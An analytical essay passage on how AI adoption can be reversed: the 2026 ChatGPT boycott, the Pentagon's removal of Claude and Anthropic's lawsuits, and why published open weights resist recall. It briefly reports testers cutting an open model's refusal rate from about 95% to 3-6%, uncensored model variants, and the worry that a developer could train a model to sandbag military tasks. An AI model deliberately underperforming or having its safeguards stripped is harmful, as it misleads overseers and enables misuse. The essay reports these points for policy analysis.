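The amendment did not end the boycott. According to Huang (2026) in *State of AI 2026*, American deletions of the ChatGPT app peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at about three times the usual rate. Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) cites further Sensor Tower estimates that deletions were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April. ChatGPT had grown a lot over that year, so deletions would have risen somewhat without a boycott, but the smaller increase in April is consistent with a weakening protest.

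ChatGPT kept attracting new users. Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT only from 1 to 5 March, though the gap remained much narrower afterwards than before. In May, ChatGPT's app reached one billion monthly users worldwide.

ChatGPT did lose share to its rivals, according to two analytics firms. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) estimates that ChatGPT's share of people using AI assistants fell below half in March for the first time. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) shows the same trend among American app users, with ChatGPT's share falling from 45.3% in January to 38.1% in April and Claude's rising from 1.5% to 13.1%.

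The boycott explains only some of this. Google's Gemini was spreading through Android phones, and Claude appealed to professionals for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing memories, which made switching easier for people who had spent months telling ChatGPT about themselves. The GPT-4o protesters could perhaps have moved a companion's memories to another service, but not the model that gave it its character.

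None of these figures tracks the people who deleted ChatGPT, so the number who returned is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Apptopia, which compared how long people spent in ChatGPT during the 30 days before and after they downloaded Claude. Their daily time in ChatGPT fell by 13.5%. These people were not necessarily protesting, but the result suggests that many of them kept using both chatbots.

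QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, and its complaints had widened to include OpenAI's power and ambitions as the company considered going public (Caswell 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). A lasting boycott could make investors nervous, but it has no direct effect on the military's use of the models, which does not depend on ChatGPT's subscribers.

### How providers can take away the means of refusing

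People who left ChatGPT could switch to another chatbot, and the GPT-4o protesters could at least select the old model from a menu once OpenAI restored it. A provider can remove options like these without banning anything. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) traces how this happened to earlier tools that acted for users, including ad blockers and spam filters.

An ad blocker is a small program that people add to their browser. It compares each request a web page sends with a list of known advertising addresses and cancels any that match. Volunteers maintained the main list, EasyList, in public. Anyone who disagreed with an entry could argue against it or copy the list and change it.

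Google, the largest seller of advertising, also makes the Chrome browser. In 2019 it announced Manifest V3, a redesign of the rules for Chrome extensions. Ad blockers had been able to inspect each request and decide what to do with it. Manifest V3 instead requires them to give Chrome a limited set of filtering rules in advance, which Chrome then applies. Chrome could no longer run the volunteers' lists in full, although Google had not banned ad blocking or changed EasyList.

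Google said the change would improve security and speed. Both reasons have some merit, because malicious extensions could abuse the old powers and about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules did nothing in typical browsing. Developers also disagree about how much blocking ability Chrome users lost. Firefox kept the older method, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. Chrome users who object can therefore switch to Firefox, but this doesn't change the rules for everyone still using Chrome.

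Spam filtering is a less comfortable example because most users gained from it. In the 1990s, volunteers published lists of computers that sent junk mail, and any email operator could use them. The lists sometimes unfairly blocked whole regions or providers because of a few abusers, but their criteria were fairly open, and people on a list could dispute it. Spammers then began sending through huge networks of hijacked home computers. Large email companies responded with AI classifiers trained on their own customers' mail, which worked much better than the lists. Senders get no explanation from these classifiers when a message disappears, and the main industry group that sets delivery standards meets in private. As a result, small senders lost most of their ability to challenge a decision.

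Gamba and colleagues conclude that users can keep challenging such decisions as long as they have enough information to judge the system without the provider's help, technology that the provider does not control, and a formal way to object. They base this on their interpretation of four histories, mostly American and European, which they chose themselves. They admit that the spam case does not show whether better filtering required the loss of open debate. I expect some loss in any case, since publishing a filter's criteria also helps spammers.

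ChatGPT's users had little of any of the three. When OpenAI began switching models during emotional conversations, a user could select GPT-4o and still get answers from a different model. OpenAI presented the switching as a safety measure, and it may well have protected some vulnerable people, but it also let OpenAI override a user's choice without removing the option from the menu.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping or booking travel for a user, could extend this problem to much more of daily life. Most large developers have adopted a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, for connecting agents to outside services. It affects which tools an agent can use and what data it may pass on. Anyone can propose changes to the standard or run their own software with it, so users still have more freedom than they had with spam filters. But most people use agents that run on a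 provider's servers, and the provider decides which services those agents may contact. Companies also control the budget and membership rules of the foundation that oversees the standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all have seats on its board, but no users' organisation does. Many users switched from ChatGPT to Claude in March, but switching may not help someone who dislikes a rule in the standard, because both products use it.

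## The Pentagon removes Claude from its own networks

The US Defense Department took about seven months to stop using Claude, whereas a person can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in a few minutes. The department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using Claude in February 2026 and finished around the end of September, a month later than it had first planned.

The department was ending a deployment it had chosen itself, so its decision isn't a reversal in the sense used here. Anthropic attempted a reversal when it went to court to undo the penalties that came with the order. The removal is still a good measure of how hard it is to switch AI suppliers, because the buyer had almost every advantage. It had a huge budget, several rival suppliers wanted the work, and Anthropic accepted that its customer was free to leave.

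### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The Pentagon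 maintained that no supplier should be able to veto military decisions.

On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

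Anthropic refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the talks and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Anthropic's chief executive that he thought the two sides were "very close". The next day Michael announced that there were no negotiations.

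Meanwhile, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) reports that the military kept using Claude in its operations in Iran. It did so partly through the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps select targets. A department could sincerely distrust a supplier and still think that removing its product mid-campaign was more dangerous, so using a supposed security threat in a war may be less inconsistent than it looks.

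### Did the Pentagon meet its deadline?

On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, instructed commanders to remove Claude within 180 days, starting with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that some users could apply to keep Claude for longer. According to CBS News, only Davies could approve these requests, and only for mission-critical work.

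On 2 April she sent a second, almost identical memo that restarted the 180 days, moving the deadline from 2 to 29 September. The one important difference, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), was that Davies no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". A federal judge had blocked that designation a week earlier, in an order due to take effect on 2 April. The Pentagon's lawyers probably wanted a removal order that did not depend on the designation, in which case the extra four weeks may have been accidental.

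Each level of the hierarchy then wrote its own instructions. The Air Force took until 21 May to issue an order less than a page long, and its research laboratory wrote to contractors on 9 July.

| Date in 2026 | Progress | Deadline at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies sends her first memo | 2 September |
| 17 March | Replacing Claude in Iran operations is still over a month from starting | 2 September |
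| 2 April | Davies sends her second memo | 29 September |
| June | Michael says the move is about two-thirds complete | 29 September |
| 10 September | Michael says it is about 90% complete | 29 September |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude | Passed |

The BBC's report, in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), does not make clear exactly when the Pentagon finished removing Claude. The Pentagon either met the September deadline or missed it by a few days, but it clearly missed Hegseth's original deadline. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

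The progress figures deserve some caution because both came from Michael, who had an incentive to describe the move as smooth and did not explain what the percentages counted. Contractors report their own compliance, so it is hard to know whether they all finished. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, and it is unclear whether the agency has stopped.

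### What had to change

**Access to the model.** Anthropic supplied Claude to the Pentagon or its contractors, who ran it in their own secure cloud. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off, so the buyer controlled access to the model. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* quotes a source close to Palantir who called swapping models "simple", and estimates that it takes minutes. Palantir has an interest in making its platform sound flexible, but the claim is plausible because much of the software around a model sends it text and receives text back, so connecting a different model can be little more than a change of settings.

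Software built around Claude may not work properly with a new model, which may answer differently. Suppose an analyst's program asks Claude to extract places and times from a hundred reports and passes the results to a mapping tool. If the replacement writes dates differently, the map could fail, or show an event on the wrong day without anyone noticing. Someone has to rewrite the instructions and test them again. Maven contained many such prompts and workflows, some built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. A Reuters report published by the radio station WDEZ in March quoted a source who expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software.

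Contractors had to find Claude before they could remove it. Software companies often use one another's products, so a firm may not know that an application it bought from one supplier relies on a model from another. The firm may also struggle to confirm that its software contains no open-source code from Anthropic.

Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model before approving it for operations. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon completed the move in about seven months. Saunders may have assumed a more complete rebuild than most systems needed, or officials may have approved replacements faster than usual. Faster approval could have meant weaker checks, but there is no public evidence of that.

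People who use a model for months learn where it tends to go wrong. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. She argued that after a switch, people may keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Staff with the most elaborate workflows would have the most to relearn.

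In early March, Scientific American predicted that retraining people would take much longer than swapping the model. The seven months that followed are consistent with this, because the swap itself can account for only a small part of them. But the total alone doesn't show how much of the time went to retraining and how much to approvals, rebuilding and paperwork.

Some of the delay was also deliberate. Pentagon staff told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to build workflows. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping for a settlement. Contractors had to choose between switching quickly to a rival and withdrawing in a way that would let them return. Keeping that option open made sense for each of them, but it delayed compliance with the order.

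### The bill

Nobody seems to have published the total cost of removing Claude. Palantir's Maven-related contracts have a potential value of more than $1 billion, but only part of the software they cover needed rebuilding. Much of the cost was probably lost working time. One official described staff using Excel to search large datasets that Claude had handled.

If, hypothetically, 20,000 people each lost two hours a week for 13 weeks, the Pentagon would lose 520,000 hours, about a year's work for 250 people. This would seriously disrupt the units that relied on Claude most, but a department with nearly three million personnel could absorb it.

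Michael said in September that the move had "been great". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports his claim that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. Michael and the contractor could both be right, since the rival models had six months to improve between their statements.

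Michael also said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, no matter which company built it. An emergency forced the Pentagon to approve several models, which should make it easier to change suppliers next time.

### The right to leave and the power to punish

Anthropic disputed the government's power to drive away its other customers, but it never claimed that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

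The full set of penalties could cost Anthropic far more than losing the Pentagon contract. The contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year, which is about 0.5% of the nearly $20 billion in annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for in March. The company told the court that the full penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic had an incentive to estimate high because it was suing for relief, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the ban. Under Hegseth's original wording, a manufacturer of military aircraft could not have used Claude even in its payroll office. The Pentagon later limited the ban to work on defence contracts.

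Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. A 2010 law allows the department to exclude a supplier from national security systems if an adversary might use the supplier to sabotage or spy on those systems. Anthropic challenged its designation under that law before Judge Rita Lin in California. The other law, from 2018, covers supply-chain security in federal purchasing, and challenges to designations under it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

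Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, *U.S. judge blocks Pentagon’s ‘Orwellian notion’*, 2026). Her injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to do so.

The Washington court, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war.

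Lin made her decision final on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond and gone beyond what the 2010 law allows. In his four-page memo, Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

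That worry has some basis, because a developer that objects to some military uses could train its next model to perform badly at them, and a buyer might not notice. But Anthropic had openly stated its limits for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it security clearance and praised its work. Lin also found no evidence that the company would sabotage a model.

A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). He was referring to the designation under the 2018 law, which was still in force. The Washington court upheld it on 25 September, with one judge dissenting, and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

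Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not much to base a forecast on, and the court had still not decided on the request in November.

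The lawsuits gave Anthropic partial protection. Lin's rulings removed the legal basis for the widest penalties, and Davies stopped using the label in her instructions. But Claude's removal continued, as the injunction allowed. Even if Anthropic won before the full court, Claude would return only if the Pentagon chose it again and paid to rebuild its systems a second time. The cost of switching slowed Claude's removal, and it now discourages the Pentagon from dropping Claude's replacements.

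### The same exit for a small state

Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on 27 February, the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. On 2 March, as the health department was disabling Claude, officials there told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

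A small public agency that uses a chatbot only in a web browser could probably leave just as quickly. Leaving is harder once an agency has built other systems around the model, and having fewer of them to replace may not make it faster. Suppose, using invented figures, that each integration takes a team four weeks to rebuild and test. A large department with 300 integrations and 60 teams would finish in 20 weeks, while a small state's ministry with 30 integrations and two teams would need 60 weeks. The ministry could hire more engineers if it had the money, but it may also have to find a supplier that handles its language well and meets its data protection rules.

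The ministry would also be in a weaker position than the Pentagon while it was leaving. The Pentagon's copies of Claude kept working for seven months because they ran on servers that it or its contractors controlled. A ministry using an ordinary hosted model could lose access in an evening, as foreign customers of Fable did in June, and would then have to do without the model while it built the replacement.

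Fixing even routine problems can depend on the supplier's goodwill. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the agency needed Anthropic and its partners to resolve the issue. They did so promptly, but a health agency in a small country might wait longer for the same help.

A small state can reduce these risks before it signs a contract. It can plan for a second supplier, as Cornelißen advises European companies to do, and require the seller to continue the service for a fixed period after either side ends the contract. Trump secured Anthropic's help with the Pentagon's phase-out by threatening "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not cooperate, though the company had already offered to help. A ministry buying from a foreign company would need its contract to guarantee such help.

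## What can be undone after a model's weights are published

Once a model's weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can run it for as long as they want, with the same independence the Pentagon had while it phased out Claude. Neither the developer nor its government can withdraw the model everywhere, though they can make it harder to find, run or sell.

### Why copies outlast their publisher

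*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Downloading them over a one-gigabit connection would take a little over two hours. The files are growing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At four bits each, a common level of compression, they would fill 1.4 terabytes and take about an hour longer to download.

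A copy of the weights is identical to the original and needs nothing further from the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that it cannot make anyone install it.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 AI chips that training may require with the "few" that can run the result. The largest open models need somewhat more than a few, because 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill ten chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Ten such chips probably cost several hundred thousand dollars, too much for most households but not for a university or a well-funded criminal group.

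In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded it by then, and that they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Android Authority noted that the WizardLM project's own Discord channel seemed to link to further copies. OctoAI, a hosting company, had also put the model on its servers, and it invited readers of its *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* to try it there after Microsoft had withdrawn it.

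A regulator would have been in a worse position than Microsoft, because it would have had to notice the release, decide what to do and persuade the company to act within those few hours. Microsoft may not have tried very hard to remove the copies, because nobody had shown that the untested model was dangerous.

Giving the weights only to selected people does not necessarily keep them from becoming public. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download.

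*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) measures the spread of models that people have altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Other users repackaged each model an average of 2.4 times, into compressed formats that run on cheaper hardware. They made about 1,800 repackaged versions of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model.

Those extra copies make a takedown much less likely to succeed. Suppose the authorities have a 90% chance of finding and removing each copy, and finding one does not help them find another. The chance that at least one copy survives is then 10% with one copy, 65% with ten, and over 99% with fifty. Searching for a model's name or file fingerprint would catch many copies at once, so the authorities may do better than this on public websites. They do worse with copies on private drives, which no search will find.

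The same study found that people building applications respond more to compressed, ready-to-run versions than to raw uploads. Removing those compressed versions might therefore reduce ordinary use even when the original is still available somewhere.

### What authorities can still restrict

Hosting sites can remove downloads at a government's request, and a recall of an open model under EU law would have much the same effect. The *International AI Safety Report* considers removal a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere.

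A model is much easier to withdraw before its weights are published. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot opened the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, Moonshot could have switched the model off, and the Chinese government could have ordered it to do so. Foreign regulators never had the power to shut it down, and no one did after the weights were published.

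Once people have the files, the closest thing to a chokepoint is the hardware needed to run the model. Most users can't afford ten specialised chips, so they use the largest open models through hosting companies. A government can order hosts on its territory to drop a model, and it can require licences to sell or rent chips. These measures work best against businesses with many customers. They have little effect on a cluster that its owner bought years ago, or on a host in a country that hasn't adopted similar rules.

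Governments can also stop using a model themselves and make their suppliers do the same. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology. It excludes national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. The department relied on a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing.

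Washington clearly had the authority to order federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products, and the agencies have every reason to comply. But private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Agencies also have to find DeepSeek before they can remove it, which may be difficult when a supplier has built it into another product.

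### Chinese models inside American products

Two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, think the United States is repeating a mistake it made with Chinese telephone equipment. In a report of 20 November 2026, they warn that if Chinese open models become established in American companies, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

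In the foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairs recall that Congress received a warning in 2012 about the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. Phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairs argue that AI models are harder to trace, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product.

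Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the public learned this only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model many times and never deploy it, or download it once and serve millions of people.

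The evidence on how hard it is to replace a model is less alarming. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (Prokerala, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on a significant scale. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. DoorDash had an incentive to play down its dependence, and a hospital with two programmers might need longer. Still, even the foreword describes replacing a model as taking months. It seems plausible that replacing the models across the whole economy would take years and cost billions if adoption continues, but the evidence from the three companies in the investigation doesn't establish this.

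For some companies, the larger cost of switching models comes after the switch. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (Li, 2026) reports that the San Francisco start-up Lindy.ai moved from Claude to DeepSeek-V4 and cut the cost of running its AI to a tenth. The article appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, but the founder had told American public radio the same thing. If Lindy.ai had to return to its old supplier at the old prices, its bill would rise tenfold, however quickly it switched. In July, 179 American founders and companies asked the White House to keep access to open models, including foreign ones.

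A ban on Chinese models would cost American organisations less if they had a good American open model to use instead. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) says the committees examined whether national strategy leaves American organisations to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones. A bill described in The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Amazon published a strong open model, Ergo, on 1 December, but it still trails the best Chinese one by about three months of progress.

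The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help trace whichever models Congress decides to restrict. These are sensible tools for controlling domestic use, but they would not remove copies from servers abroad.

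### How long would a withdrawn model stay scarce?

Open models also limit what a government can achieve by withdrawing a hosted one. Suppose it does so because the model is dangerously good at something. Its abilities stay scarce only until somebody publishes an open model that matches them:

*days of scarcity = days from the hosted model's release to the first open match − days it was on the market before withdrawal.*

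*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) offers a way to estimate the first number: count the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model on a general index of ability. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

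Other estimates differ. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives a range of 2.2 to 9.8 months for different models. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The larger gap on private tests suggests some open models do better on familiar tests than on new problems.

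| Assumed lag | Scarcity if withdrawn after 3 days | Scarcity if withdrawn after 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro at publication) | 61 days | 4 days |
| 93 days (the gap on 3 December) | 90 days | 33 days |
| 175 days (Amazon Ergo at publication) | 172 days | 115 days |
| 270 days (about nine months) | 267 days | 210 days |

With a lag of about three months, a government that acts in the first week gets nearly three months of scarcity, and one that waits three months gets none. The calculation makes four assumptions:

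- No rival offers an equally capable hosted model. If one does, the abilities are not scarce even on the day of the withdrawal.
- The withdrawal does not slow down open developers. It might, because the House chairs say Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and they can't harvest answers from a model that is switched off.
- A general score is a fair guide to the dangerous ability.
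- Developers keep publishing their best weights, and the people who worry the government can run them.

The third assumption seems doubtful for hacking. In September 2026, according to the House chairs, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The lag in this skill was therefore closer to five months than three. The open model's safeguards gave little protection. Bot Mutiny's account of the House report says that, for about $4,400, testers cut the open model's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

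The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June. Raschka's figures imply that Kimi K3, published in July, scored below Fable 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first of the open models he names to score higher, and its weights came out 148 days after Fable 5's release. If the government had never lifted its order, foreign customers would have waited almost five months for an open substitute, or about two weeks less if they were willing to use Moonshot's hosted service.

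The same open model therefore caught up with both Fable 5, after 148 days, and Fable 5.1, after 64. Raschka's method counts only the shorter gap, because it measures from the latest model that the open one has caught up with. Three months is therefore probably a low forecast for any particular hosted model. A few months may be long enough to repair the most widely used software before attackers get the same tool, provided the people repairing it keep their own access.

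### Fifteen ways to lose the option of restraint

To keep abilities scarce for longer, governments would have to stop other developers from training equivalent models. Barnett describes how they could do this and what might make it impossible. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

Under Barnett's plan, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power and move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track the production of new chips, check that nobody uses existing ones for banned training, and restrict research that would let developers train powerful models with less computing power. Each state would also let others verify that it was complying. People could keep using today's models, which Barnett does not class as *catastrophically dangerous*. He uses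 that term for models that could cause a catastrophe, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either.

He lists 15 developments that would threaten the plan and rates how reversible each would be. The table separates the mainly technical problems from the mainly political ones.

| Barnett's rating | Mainly technology | Mainly politics |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse (5) | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI or gains from running models for longer; development of dangerous models; release of dangerous models; release of models that can survive without human help | None |
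| Difficult (6) | Chips too scattered to track; new chip production too scattered to track; training across many small clusters | Failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible (4) | Ways to fool chip monitoring | Influence of AI companies; states' refusal of verification; weak deterrence |

All five developments in the top row involve knowledge or files, which are easy to copy and hard to take back, so politics matters mostly before they happen. For example, a government can forbid a company to publish weights, but once they are published, a later government can't undo that by changing the law.

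The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and some are open to challenge. Barnett writes that widespread proliferation of AI hardware "might be effectively irreversible", yet rates losing track of existing chips as only difficult to reverse. The second rating seems better to me, because chips break down and become obsolete, unlike methods or files. Governments that control the production of new chips could regain much of their influence by waiting, although a few old chips can still run a dangerous model.

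Training across many small clusters is also rated "difficult", although a published technique is as hard to unlearn as any other. Barnett notes that governments could respond by limiting the size or memory of unmonitored clusters. But they could also respond to more efficient training, at least for a time, by lowering the computing limit. The ratings seem to mix whether anyone can undo a development with whether governments can compensate for it.

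They could not compensate forever. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 100,000 chips today, training an equally capable one would take about 400 after five years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. Keeping the weights secret would not prevent this, since other developers could eventually train an equivalent from scratch.

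The rating for *developing* a dangerous model, even without releasing it, depends on how much proof of deletion other states demand. An honest company can delete its own files, but ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett argues that there is no known way to prove to a rival that none remain. A government that only had to satisfy itself that they were gone might find this difficult but not impossible.

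The four "reversible" developments may not stay reversible for long. Barnett's own chart of causes shows that a state's refusal of verification, or a successful attempt to trick chip monitoring, could lead directly to the development of a dangerous model. Weak deterrence could cause research limits to fail, which would let more efficient training methods spread. A new government could agree to inspections that its predecessor refused, but it could not undo what developers had learned or built in the meantime.

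Barnett therefore recommends acting early, because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. This argument applies equally to any date and almost any restriction, which weakens it. It is most persuasive for measures that are cheap and easy to drop, such as recording where large numbers of chips are.

### A copy nobody can recall

Barnett asks whether *major* governments will keep their options, but one of his recommendations would reduce the options of small governments. He suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and offering them cloud access instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres. A small state that followed this advice could use powerful models only as long as the owners of those data centres, and their governments, allowed it.

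June's cut-off of Fable showed why a small state might prefer an open model. If the state has downloaded the model and owns the hardware to run it, nobody abroad can switch it off by sending a letter. The state gives up the chance that someone will recall the model if it proves harmful, but it could never have ordered a recall itself, so it loses much less than a government with authority over the developer.

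Keeping a standby copy as insurance can be worth the money even if cut-offs are rare. Suppose a ministry relies on a foreign hosted model and has a 5% chance each year of losing it for three months, with each month's loss costing $2 million. Its expected loss is $300,000 a year. A standby copy that prevented 80% of the damage would save an average of $240,000 a year. If servers cost $400,000 and last four years, and electricity and staff cost another $100,000 a year, the standby costs $200,000 a year, slightly less than it saves. If the risk were below about 4% a year, the standby would cost more than it saves unless the ministry also used the servers for everyday work or shared them with a neighbour.

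The copy would also help before any cut-off, because a state with a working substitute loses less by blocking a hosted service. It can also protect the state if the open model's developer later restricts access. The House chairs report that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Neither step would disable the files a ministry already has, though a new licence might stop it from using later versions.

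This protection has limits. A stored copy falls further behind the best hosted models until someone publishes a better open one. The ministry needs chips to run the model, and a foreign government that controls their export can block further sales. It also needs people who can test the model for faults. Researchers cited in the House report found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects.

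Published weights can't be recalled from criminals either. Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. The House chairs cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea's privacy regulator could negotiate with DeepSeek over its app in 2025, but if the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, the regulator had nobody to negotiate with.

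## Data centres, compute contracts and exported chips under a new government

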